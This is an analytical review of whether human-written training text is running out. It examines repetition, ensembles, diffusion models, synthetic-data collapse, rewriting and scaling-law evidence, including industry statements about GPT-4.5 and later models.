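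The second remedy was ensembling, which meant training several models on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each model started from different random parameters and saw the text in a different order. One explanation for why this helps is that a text often contains several clues to the next word. A single model tends to rely on one of them, but separately trained models rely on different ones, so the average uses more of the clues. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the loss of 3.43 that a single model could only approach, whatever its size. The best ensemble settings used twice as many passes over the text and half the weight decay, which leaves each model somewhat overfitted.

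Extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models gave an asymptote of 3.17. The researchers estimate that the original recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach it. That estimate comes from fitting curves to the end points of other fitted curves, so the safer figure is the 3.75-fold data saving from the best ensemble they actually trained, made up of five 1.4-billion-parameter models.

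An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues avoided this by distillation, training a single small model on a mixture of the original text and text that an ensemble had generated. The distilled model, with 300 million parameters, kept 83 per cent of the improvement from an ensemble of eight models.

This bears directly on Silver and Sutton's supply claim, which is about the knowledge that training extracts from human data. The 200 million tokens were the same throughout, and models trained with the standard recipe had missed a good deal of what could be learned from them. Ensembling has long been familiar in other kinds of machine learning, but developers had little reason to use it for pretraining while they could download more text.

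### The gain on mathematical text

The largest gain in the study concerns mathematics. Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2 3B, a small base model from Meta, and continued its pretraining on 4 billion tokens from MegaMath-Web-Pro, a dataset of mathematical text with 73 billion tokens. They measured the average score on three sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Text used | Average score (per cent) |
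|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | none | 24.3 |
| Existing recipe | 4 billion tokens | 30.6 |
| Smaller batches | 4 billion tokens | 34.5 |
| Smaller batches, repeated text | 4 billion tokens | 35.8 |
| The same, ensemble of eight | 4 billion tokens | 40.6 |
| Existing recipe | 73 billion tokens | 39.2 |

(A batch is the text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters.) The ensemble did better with 4 billion tokens than the existing recipe did with all 73 billion, which the researchers describe as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

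The comparison favors the new method because the model trained on 73 billion tokens kept its original settings. Smaller batches, which helped a lot on 4 billion tokens, might also have improved that model. No single model trained on 4 billion tokens matched it, and neither did an ensemble of two. Weight decay, which was important in the other experiments, did not help.

The result is also limited as evidence about the supply claim, because that claim concerns text that would improve a *strong* model. The base model solved only 7 per cent of MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best ensemble solved 23.5 per cent.

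### Whether diffusion models learn more from the same text

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model instead learns to restore a random selection of hidden tokens in a passage, using the remaining tokens before and after them. Each pass hides different tokens, so repeating a passage gives the model a partly new task.

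That ought to make repetition more useful, and two studies found that it did. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), diffusion models did worse than autoregressive ones at first but overtook them when there was enough computation for many passes over the data. Ni, Liu and colleagues found the same crossover in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025). It came earlier for larger models and later when there was more or better text. In their largest test, they trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code for roughly 150 passes, or about 1.5 trillion tokens in total. It overtook an autoregressive model trained with matched settings.

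The dispute is about those matched settings. The usual weight decay of 0.1 is far too weak for an autoregressive model that sees the same text many times, so the autoregressive models in the comparison may have been badly trained. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of diffusion's advantage to the random hiding of tokens, and reports that autoregressive models do as well or better with enough weight decay and dropout (switching off random parts of the model during training). Ni and colleagues had tried adding noise to the inputs and parameters of autoregressive models, and report that this helped but did not close the gap with diffusion.

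The clearest test is by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* compares diffusion and autoregressive models under both the usual weight decay and strong weight decay. The models had 257 million parameters and were trained on 100 million unique tokens. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a much lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the autoregressive model 3.42. A diffusion model's reported loss is only an upper bound on its true loss, so the result with strong weight decay is effectively a tie. The two kinds of model were also about even at 140 million and 664 million parameters.

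Most of the reported advantage, then, probably came from weak regularisation, meaning that too little was done to discourage memorisation. The Python result could still be an exception, because it involved a hundred times more unique text than this test.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether hiding tokens still helps when weight decay is strong. They trained ordinary autoregressive models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden. This lowered the loss at every model size they tried, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, though only by 0.006 for the smallest model and about 0.03 for the largest. They estimated that the method was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. It also worked on code. Their most striking result on a practical test was a rise from 45 per cent to 55 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but this is less impressive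 than it looks because guessing gives 50.

### Repeating only the scarce part

Developers rarely have to repeat all of their training data. Mathematical text may be scarce while ordinary web text is still plentiful, and a training run can combine the two. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) studied such mixtures in more than 2,000 runs at Apple, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. Depending on the run, the scarce component was a language such as German or Swahili, mathematical web pages, or a small selection of high-quality text.

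They found that a model can train on the scarce component 15 to 20 times before its loss on that component starts to rise, compared with the four or so repetitions that developers usually allow. The plentiful text keeps supplying fresh material, which makes it harder for the model to memorise the scarce text. Fifteen passes over the 73 billion tokens of MegaMath-Web-Pro would come to 1.1 trillion tokens, or 3 per cent of a training run as long as Qwen3's. But the best number of repetitions fell as models grew, and the largest model in the study was hundreds of times smaller than the leading ones.

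A stricter quality filter leaves less text, which forces more repetition. Sedova and colleagues compared filters of different strictness on the same collection of documents. After 30 billion training tokens, training on the top 10 per cent of documents gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1 per cent. The best filter also became looser as training went on. If the best filter depends on the training budget, estimates of the stock of text cannot assume that a fixed share of the web is usable, because that share rises as developers' computation grows relative to their supply of text.

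### The repetition allowance in the stock estimates

Later work mostly supports the factor of 3 to 5 that Villalobos and colleagues allowed for repetition, and their decision to lower the upper end from 15 to 5 now looks wise. Lovelace and colleagues refitted R* and obtained 7.8 on their own runs, 14.0 with strong weight decay, and 23.8 on the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues. Depending on which value is used, sixteen epochs are worth from 7.6 to 12.1 times the unique text, but the range for four epochs is only 3.5 to 3.8 times.

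The overfitting penalty is harder to estimate. A run that makes four passes over 100 trillion unique tokens, with a model of 20 trillion parameters to match, would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOPs, the size Epoch AI expects for the largest run of 2028. For this run, the simplest version of the penalty adds 0.014 to the loss. The version that fits best adds 1.7, which would roughly double the loss and is hardly believable. Yet both versions closely fit the same set of experiments, explaining 98 and 99.7 per cent of the variation respectively.

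Even 0.014 would matter, because with the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, going from 100 trillion to 400 trillion fresh tokens lowers the loss by only 0.016. This comparison is rough at best, since it combines constants from different experiments, but it suggests that we can't assume even four passes over the same text would work nearly as well as fresh text in a run of that size.

Gains from better training methods add to the allowance for repeating text, because the recipe that Kim and colleagues improved on already repeated its text. If demand kept growing at its past rate and their fivefold saving held for the whole web, the stock would run out 1.9 years later. The 1.3-fold saving from hiding tokens would delay that date by less than four months.

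### From millions of tokens to trillions

It is uncertain whether the savings would hold at larger scales. Kim and colleagues tested theirs on up to 1.6 billion tokens and Xu and colleagues on up to 400 million, while Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion. An analysis that Kim and colleagues call preliminary gives some reason for optimism. As the amount of text grows, their recipes improve at nearly the same rate as each other, which would keep the saving constant at any scale.

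Fitted curves can agree with the experiments but differ widely beyond them. With unlimited text, the curves of Kim and colleagues level off at a loss between 1.89 and 1.96. The law that Xu and colleagues fitted for a similar recipe, on text from the same web collection, levels off at 0.306, which would make human writing far more predictable than other studies have found. Yet this law also fits the results of Kim and colleagues better than competing laws do. Extrapolation can also fail over much shorter distances. When Sedova and colleagues fitted their law to all but their largest model and used it to predict that model's results, it explained 65 per cent of the variation for German and 73 per cent for mathematics.

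The broad findings deserve more confidence than the numbers. Several groups, using different text and software, found that repeating text a few times does little harm, that large models overfit sooner, and that the usual weight decay is too weak for repeated text. There is less reason to expect the same multiplier at every scale.

The compute required is a separate obstacle. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had 35 parameters for every unique token. Using their recipe in the same proportions on 100 trillion tokens, with 16 passes, would take about 3 × 10^31 FLOPs, several hundred times the run expected for 2028. Using it on the 73 billion tokens of MegaMath-Web-Pro would take about 2 × 10^25, or 4 per cent of the estimate for Grok 4. It would also mean extrapolating from the largest experiment by a factor of 46 instead of 60,000. A developer could therefore try these methods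 on the text of a single field long before anyone could try them on the whole web.

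## Training on text that models write

Developers can get more out of a fixed collection of pages by training on it more times and using better training methods. They can also have a model write new pages, which takes computing power but no human authors. Whether these pages add to the supply of training data or only rework what is already there depends on what besides the model is used to produce them.

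In free generation, the model writes only from what it has learned, and the developer trains on the result. In rewriting, the model restates a human document, perhaps as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers, so the document supplies most of the content. In checked generation, a program such as a proof checker rejects the outputs that fail, and its verdicts provide information that the model did not have.

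### How free generation loses rare cases

The best-known warning about free generation is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a model has learned the frequency of every fact perfectly, including one that appears on one web page in a million. If the model writes a million pages, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains that fact. A second model trained only on those pages would then give the fact a probability of zero. If three pages happened to contain it, the second model would treat it as three times as common as it really is. Frequencies drift at random in this way from one generation to the next, and once a fact's frequency reaches zero, no later model can recover it.

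Shumailov and colleagues proved that training each model only on the previous model's output is certain to end in a model that produces one item over and over. With a million pages per generation, sampling alone would take roughly a million generations to reach that point, far more than anyone will train. But sampling already removes many of the rarest facts in the first generation.

Real models lose variety faster, because they make two further kinds of error. A network may be unable to represent the true pattern, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. Training may also fail to find the best fit that the network could represent. Each generation learns its predecessor's errors. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases "early model collapse". In "late model collapse", the output hardly resembles the original data.

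Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue every 64-token passage, fine-tuned the next model on the continuations, and repeated the cycle. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

The average damage was smaller than this example suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in the 2023 version of the experiment, perplexity on real text levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly. Their experiment also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search discards rare wording by design, so the experiment probably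 overstates how fast rare wording would disappear with ordinary sampling.

### Adding synthetic text without discarding human text

Developers have no reason to discard human text when they add synthetic text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares two policies. Replacement trains each model only on its predecessor's output, while accumulation trains it on the original data plus the output of every earlier model.

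For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, they could calculate the error exactly. If c is the first model's error, the error after n generations is

replacement: c × n

accumulation: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the accumulation formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The tenth generation's noise affects only a tenth of the accumulated data, and because the error is squared, that noise adds only c/100 to the total. After ten generations, the error is 10c under replacement and 1.55c under accumulation.

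Accumulation limits the error, but the synthetic data still makes the model worse. After nine batches, the error is 55 per cent higher than it would be without them, whereas with ten times as much real data it would fall below 0.1c. In this setting, free generation adds nothing to the supply of useful data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar contrast in language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters. Loss rose with each generation under replacement, and stayed level or fell under accumulation. When the dataset grew at the same rate but contained only the latest model's output, loss still rose, though more slowly, so keeping the older text, rather than the dataset's growth, prevented the rise. The original text in these experiments was TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that poorly represents the variety of human writing. In a companion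 experiment on photographs of faces, error rose slowly even under accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

### Where the dispute stands

Much of the disagreement is about words. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, including any rise in error, an unlimited rise in error, and the loss of rare cases. One image generator's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. The researchers who trained it reported collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. (Schaeffer worked on both papers, so the review is not neutral, but the point about definitions applies to his side as well.)

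Later research is consistent about what happens when models train with no real data and with plenty of it. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models learn from synthetic data alone, and a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that regularly adding *new* real data prevents collapse.

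The cases in between remain open. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even with mixed data, and an argument that accumulation only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much synthetic data can produce a worse model than training on real data alone, as the regression formula predicts. Larger models and datasets may not help either, since *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which they made collapse worse.

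A developer who has kept an archive of the web from before ChatGPT can avoid the catastrophic version of model collapse. The loss of rare cases is harder to dismiss, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept it as a real threat. This loss matters more in mathematics and science than in everyday prose, because a technique that appears in only a handful of papers is the kind of rare case that sampling loses.

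### Rewriting human documents

Rewriting is less exposed to this problem, because every synthetic page starts from a human one. It has become a standard ingredient of pretraining. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, studied how much of it a developer should use. They extended the Chinchilla formula:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(r) + F

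Here r is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and F is the penalty that Lovelace and colleagues introduced for repeating human text. E, the loss that remains with unlimited data and an unlimited model, was a constant and now depends on r. Adding some rewrites lowers E because they supply kinds of text that the human collection lacks. The best share is often somewhere in the middle, because too many rewrites raise E by crowding out kinds of text that only the human collection has.

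Rewriting also takes computation, about four operations per token for each parameter of the rewriter, while training takes six per token for each parameter of the model being trained. Roberts and colleagues used text from SmolLM2, a rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters. At 3 × 10^18 FLOPs, the best model size under their formula is about 0.3 billion parameters, so producing a rewritten token takes four times as much computation as training on it. For a model of 22 billion parameters, it takes only 5 per cent as much. This is largely why the estimated best share rises with computation, from under 10 per cent at 3 × 10^18 FLOPs to 32 per cent at 10^22.

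They based the forecast on runs of at most 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, then tested it with four models of 22 billion parameters, each trained on 76 billion tokens. The table gives the models' results in bits per byte, which is the loss per byte of text, so lower is better. The general-text score is an average over 16 sources, from Wikipedia to 4chan. The last column gives the share of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly.

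| Model | General text | Mathematics | Code | Questions (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrites | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9 |
| 32 per cent rewrites | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2 |
| 50 per cent rewrites | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0 |
| All rewrites | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4 |
| The rewriter | 0.972 | 0.697 | 0.426 | 60.6 |

The model trained with the forecast share did best on general text, and its loss was within 1.1 per cent of the prediction. It also beat the model that rewrote its training text on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of that model's training computation.

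This is weaker evidence than it sounds that a student can surpass its teacher. The student had 13 times as many parameters, and the model trained without rewrites already beat the rewriter on six of the ten sources. Training the rewriter to follow instructions had also made it worse at predicting ordinary text. The student beats the version from before that training on only 3 of 16 sources.

The gain also depends on how good the human text is. The main experiments used FineWeb-Edu, a filtered set of educational web pages with very little code. The fitted curves imply that a model at 10^22 FLOPs would need five times as much human text to match the best mixture. If that held for the whole web, the stock of human text would run out 1.8 years later. But when Roberts and colleagues repeated part of the study on DCLM, a stronger collection, the best share fell to about 8 per cent. The DCLM curve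 gives 1.1 times as much text, or a delay of about seven weeks.

These estimates assume that human text is plentiful. Rewriting should help more when the alternative is training on the same pages again, which is the situation the supply claim describes.

### How a model can gain from rewriting its own textbook

SmolLM2 had been trained on 11 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code, so its rewrites may have added knowledge that wasn't in the original text. A second experiment by Roberts and colleagues nearly rules this out. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens of web text in a single pass. They then used 7 million tokens of examples from a stronger model, GLM-5.2, to teach it to rewrite text, and had it rewrite the 5 billion tokens many times. Finally, they trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original text and the rewrites.

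A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on the original text, with a compute budget equal to 24 passes over it, scored 1.512 bits per byte on general text. It had overfitted badly, and the best version saved earlier in training scored 1.241. At the same size and budget, the best mixture of original and rewritten text, with 71 per cent rewrites, reached about 1.165. Mixtures also beat the original text alone at the three smaller model sizes, down to 550 million parameters. The budget includes the compute for rewriting but not for training the rewriter, which adds the equivalent of about one pass.

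Almost no new facts entered, so the gain must come from what the model did with the old ones. Training had extracted only part of what the 5 billion tokens contained, as the ensembles of Kim and colleagues also showed for other text. A model that sees the same page 24 times can lower its loss by memorising the wording. If it sees the page as a tutorial, a table and a set of questions, the wording changes and the content mostly stays, so learning the content becomes the better strategy. The rewriter has also read the rest of the collection, so it can supply a step or a definition that one page omits and another includes. The information was there already, but in a form that was harder to learn from. (Whether computation can add to information in a stronger sense is a matter for a later section.)

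Two results support this explanation. First, when Roberts and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on mixtures of original text and rewrites by a 3-billion-parameter model, the best mixtures closed at most 22 per cent of the gap between models of those two sizes, so the rewriter's ability mattered fairly little. Second, rewriting helped least with knowledge questions. Mixtures improved mathematics and code at every budget, but for the 3-billion-parameter model, the original text alone worked better on knowledge questions until the budget passed six epochs. For the smallest model, rewrites helped with these questions at only one of eight budgets.

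The size of the gain is less certain. Roberts and colleagues chose their training settings using a small model and fresh text, and the previous section showed that such settings do badly when text repeats. The gain would probably have been smaller against a baseline with settings chosen for repeated text. Nobody has tried the experiment on a model with more than 3 billion parameters.

### Signs that synthetic text is doing harm

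A developer would expect diversity to fall first. *SynthSentry* (Myakala and Namburi, 2026) screens text by the variety of its vocabulary, the number of rare phrases, and how much its perplexity varies across several reference models. These statistics detect synthetic text, not whether it harms a model trained on it. In the paper's own small test, contamination did not lower a model's accuracy, and removing too much text carried its own risk. A more direct test is to keep one model trained on human text and use it to score how predictable each new batch is. In the experiments of Shumailov and colleagues, later generations produced more text that the first model found highly predictable, along with a growing tail of odd text that it would never have written.

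Average loss can hide the harm, so the developer also needs to measure loss on rare kinds of human text. For example, with half the training text rewritten, the 22-billion-parameter models' average for mathematics improved from 1.328 to 0.820, but their score on TheoremQA, a set of questions that call for university-level theorems, got worse, from 2.794 to 3.140. TheoremQA is only one test, but it covers the most advanced mathematics of the tests used.

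Errors inherited from the rewriter are harder to catch, because a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. The ten rewrites that Roberts and colleagues print contain arithmetic mistakes, invented details and, in a passage on biology, a contradiction of the source. In one, SmolLM2 dates the founding of an African development programme to 1999, though the original page gives no such date. Roberts and colleagues did not measure how common such errors are, which would require comparing a sample of rewrites with their sources. If a developer uses a single rewriter, its tendencies will recur throughout the collection. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile than drawing on many.

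### Whether models outgrow the procedure

Silver and Sutton object more generally that a strong model soon outgrows any fixed procedure for generating data. Two results are consistent with this. Roberts and colleagues describe a study in which a 123-billion-parameter model wrote mathematical text for smaller ones, and the gains levelled off at around 300 billion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that repeated rounds of training on purely synthetic data bring diminishing and eventually negative returns. But text rewritten by a 1.7-billion-parameter model still helped a model 13 times its size, so "soon" may be too strong.

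A developer can also let each new model rewrite the training text for the next. Roberts and colleagues ran only one round, so it is unknown whether a second would help. Using a larger model to rewrite the text helped only a little, which suggests that the gains would shrink quickly over further rounds. Errors could also build up, unless each model rewrote the original human text.

Checking the text a model generates avoids the objection more convincingly. Once a model reliably solves the problems it used to solve only by luck, the developer can move on to harder ones. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier findings that careless use of synthetic data can cause collapse, while careful selection can reduce that risk or even improve the model.

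Checking answers has limits too. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model has nothing to learn from, and if most of the surviving answers use the same method, rarer methods can disappear, as they do in free generation. But the problems can get harder as the model improves, which is what Silver and Sutton want from a source of data. Their objection therefore applies mainly to rewriting, and it is strongest where no reliable check exists.

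## Telling whether learning from human data is slowing

Silver and Sutton call the slowdown demonstrable, but "slowing" can mean three things. Each extra trillion tokens may improve a model less than the last trillion did, as every scaling law predicts. Large models may do worse than the scaling laws predict, which would be a surprise. Or developers may have shifted spending to other kinds of training, in which case pretraining would stop advancing whether or not it still worked. Most of the evidence people cite for a slowdown fits diminishing returns or a change in spending, and very little bears on whether the scaling laws have failed.

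### How much each doubling of text buys

In the Chinchilla formula, the loss due to limited text is B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens and β is 0.28. Doubling D multiplies this term by 2^(−0.28), or 0.82, so each doubling removes about 18 per cent of what remains. Starting from Chinchilla's own 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

| Training tokens | Loss from limited text | Gain from the last doubling |
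|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.163 | |
| 2.8 trillion | 0.134 | 0.029 |
| 5.6 trillion | 0.111 | 0.024 |
| 11.2 trillion | 0.091 | 0.020 |
| 22.4 trillion | 0.075 | 0.016 |
| 44.8 trillion | 0.062 | 0.013 |

The last doubling adds 16 times as much text as the first but lowers the loss less than half as much, so each added token lowers it only about 1/35 as much on average. Even if training sets kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year and every model performed exactly as the formula predicts, a chart of loss against time would still flatten.

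The exponent is in dispute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.28, rounded from 0.2849. *Chinchilla Scaling* recovered 240 of their results from the positions and colours of the dots on a published graph, refitted the same formula, and got 0.3658. One of the original paper's lead authors has since confirmed that the original fitting program stopped too early, so the new value is probably better.

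With the new exponent, each doubling of the text removes 22 per cent of the text term instead of 18, but the term is much smaller under the new fit. At 36 trillion tokens, the size of the training set for Alibaba's Qwen3, it is 0.023 rather than 0.066. Another doubling would lower the loss by only 0.005, compared with 0.012 under the old constants. The standard error of E, the loss that no amount of text can remove, is 0.03, which is larger than the whole remaining term. So the refit implies that more text of the same kind would lower the loss only a little, but it is too imprecise to establish the amount.

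A small drop in loss may still bring a large gain in ability. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes the proof 13 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time. Average loss can also fall with little gain in ability, because the model has become better at predicting boilerplate. In the rewriting experiments of Roberts and colleagues, average loss on mathematics fell while loss on university-level theorems rose.

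### Checking whether a model has fallen behind the law

To detect a failure of the law, a developer has to fit the formula to a series of small runs and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model before training it. If the loss is higher than predicted, either the model has learned less than it should or the formula was wrong at that scale.

These explanations are hard to tell apart. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer one. The Chinchilla formula explains 99.5 per cent of the variation in one collection of training runs, but its error is about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it (2.46 against 0.77 on the paper's measure). When fitted to a narrower selection of those runs, it has an error of 9.82 far outside the range, compared with 1.57 for the newer formula. A developer who relied on the Chinchilla formula could mistake its error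 for a slowdown.

Even with the right formula, the constants may be uncertain. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual fitting procedure, which starts a search from every point on a grid (4,500 points for the original formula) and keeps only the best result. This hides any other set of constants that fits nearly as well but gives a different prediction for a larger model.

Only a developer can run this test on a leading model, and developers rarely publish the results. Outsiders have had to rely on researchers' public statements and the benchmark scores of finished models.

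### "Peak data" and GPT-4.5

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, made the best-known statement that pretraining is reaching its limits while accepting an award at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in December 2024. He said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" because computing power is growing while the supply of data is not (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). According to The Decoder, he also used the phrase "peak data" and compared data to fossil fuels. He expected progress to come instead from text written by models, from agents (programs that act on their own over many steps), and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

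He had made a stronger claim a month earlier, telling Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, according to *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall*. The claim carries weight because few people had done more to promote scaling, though he had just founded a company to pursue other methods. He published no measurements with either statement. His premise also needs qualifying, because training sets can keep growing even if the stock of human text does not, and they did keep growing into 2025.

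Elon Musk went further, saying in a livestream reported by TRT World that AI training had exhausted "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" the year before. Yet Grok 4, which his company released later, reportedly used more pretraining data than any earlier model. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, doubted that data was running out. Asked about it at a talk, he replied that Gemini models had trained on only a portion of the available video, according to an attendee's notes published by gdymind. His point is fair for data in general but weaker for mathematics and code, which mostly exist as text.

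The first public test came in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. The company described it in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) as its largest model yet and as an example of scaling up unsupervised learning, its term for pretraining. The same page gives these scores, in per cent, beside GPT-4o, an earlier and smaller model, and o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering:

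| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark listed, and by a wide margin on facts, science and mathematics, but its reception was cool. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* found the improvement hard to notice in ordinary use, because the abilities OpenAI stressed were fewer factual errors and better emotional intelligence. The comparison with o3-mini hurt its reception more, because that small, cheap model beat GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest, by 50 points on competition mathematics and 23 on software repairs.

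Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believed OpenAI regarded GPT-4.5 as a disaster because it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. This is an outsider's interpretation. If he is right, OpenAI was disappointed by how GPT-4.5 compared with models improved by other methods. That wouldn't mean OpenAI had found that GPT-4.5 learned less than its size predicted.

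*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, an outside analysis by the blogger tmychow, compared GPT-4.5 with a prediction based on eight Llama 3 models. Meta released these models over eight months, in sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because Meta built them all at about the same time, differences between them should reflect scale more than improved methods. The analysis extended their trend to predict the improvement from using ten times GPT-4's pretraining computation, the estimated amount for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded the prediction.

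That counts against the idea that pretraining had stopped working, but the test is lenient because the trend assumes that methods stay the same, and GPT-4.5 came nearly two years after GPT-4. Nature cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, GPT-4.5 had about 70 times GPT-4's effective computation, rather than 10 times, and should have clearly beaten the trend. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4.5 also had more training after pretraining, which would raise its scores further. The result is consistent with either the scaling law or a moderate shortfall from it.

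OpenAI's researchers seem to have felt the shortage of text. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that they expected further progress to depend on learning more from limited new data.

### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less

Before GPT-5, each generation of GPT used about a hundred times as much training computation as the last. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, and this did more than any benchmark result to spread the view that scaling had ended. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a less dramatic explanation.

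Until 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more computation on pretraining than on all later stages together. The techniques behind reasoning models then made those later stages much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining computation roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a company that spends $2 million on later stages could cut its pretraining budget from $200 million to $20 million and get the same result. Epoch AI warns that the estimate is rough and varies with the benchmark, but even a threefold reduction would have made a larger pretraining run a poor investment in 2025.

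OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because experiments on large models are slow and Anthropic was winning customers for its coding models.

This shift in spending shows that pretraining had become the worse investment at the margin, not that its returns had fallen below what the scaling law predicts. The law itself predicts the small gains from pretraining in those years, because companies increased it so little. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training computation. If GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, a common estimate, the Chinchilla formula predicts that tripling the computation would lower the loss by about 0.02.

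Epoch AI also predicted that the shift would reverse. Spending on the later stages was growing about tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would soon make up a large part of the total cost, and the cheap gains would then run out. The prediction seems to have held. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI used more than 100,000 processors to train GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, in its largest training run so far.

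### What is known about pretraining since late 2025

In December 2024 The Decoder reported that Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, thought making models bigger was no longer enough and that each improvement took exponentially more effort. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, he wrote on X that pretraining had delivered a jump over Gemini 2.5 "as big as we've ever seen", with "no walls in sight". These statements are compatible, because the scaling law predicts exponentially rising effort, and a company that makes the effort can still get a large jump. But Vinyals was promoting a product, and Google published no loss figures that would let anyone check his claim.

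Other companies returned to larger models in the spring of 2026. The Next Web, in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, describes a new base model that OpenAI called "Spud" internally. Anthropic had already announced Mythos, which is larger than its previous models. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* treated the two models as a test of how much more models could improve by getting bigger. Both turned out to be strong, but neither company published an experiment that separates the effect of size from the effects of its other changes.

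OpenAI has since released the measurement that was missing. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, charts the loss of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, so it measures pretraining without any contribution from reinforcement learning. Every model predicts the same text, which was not in its training data. Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* that the text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code.

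GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The most recent models are below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 was the first to solve long-standing mathematical problems consistently. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 40 for GPT-4 and 47 for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. It is hard to predict a model's abilities from its loss without testing it.

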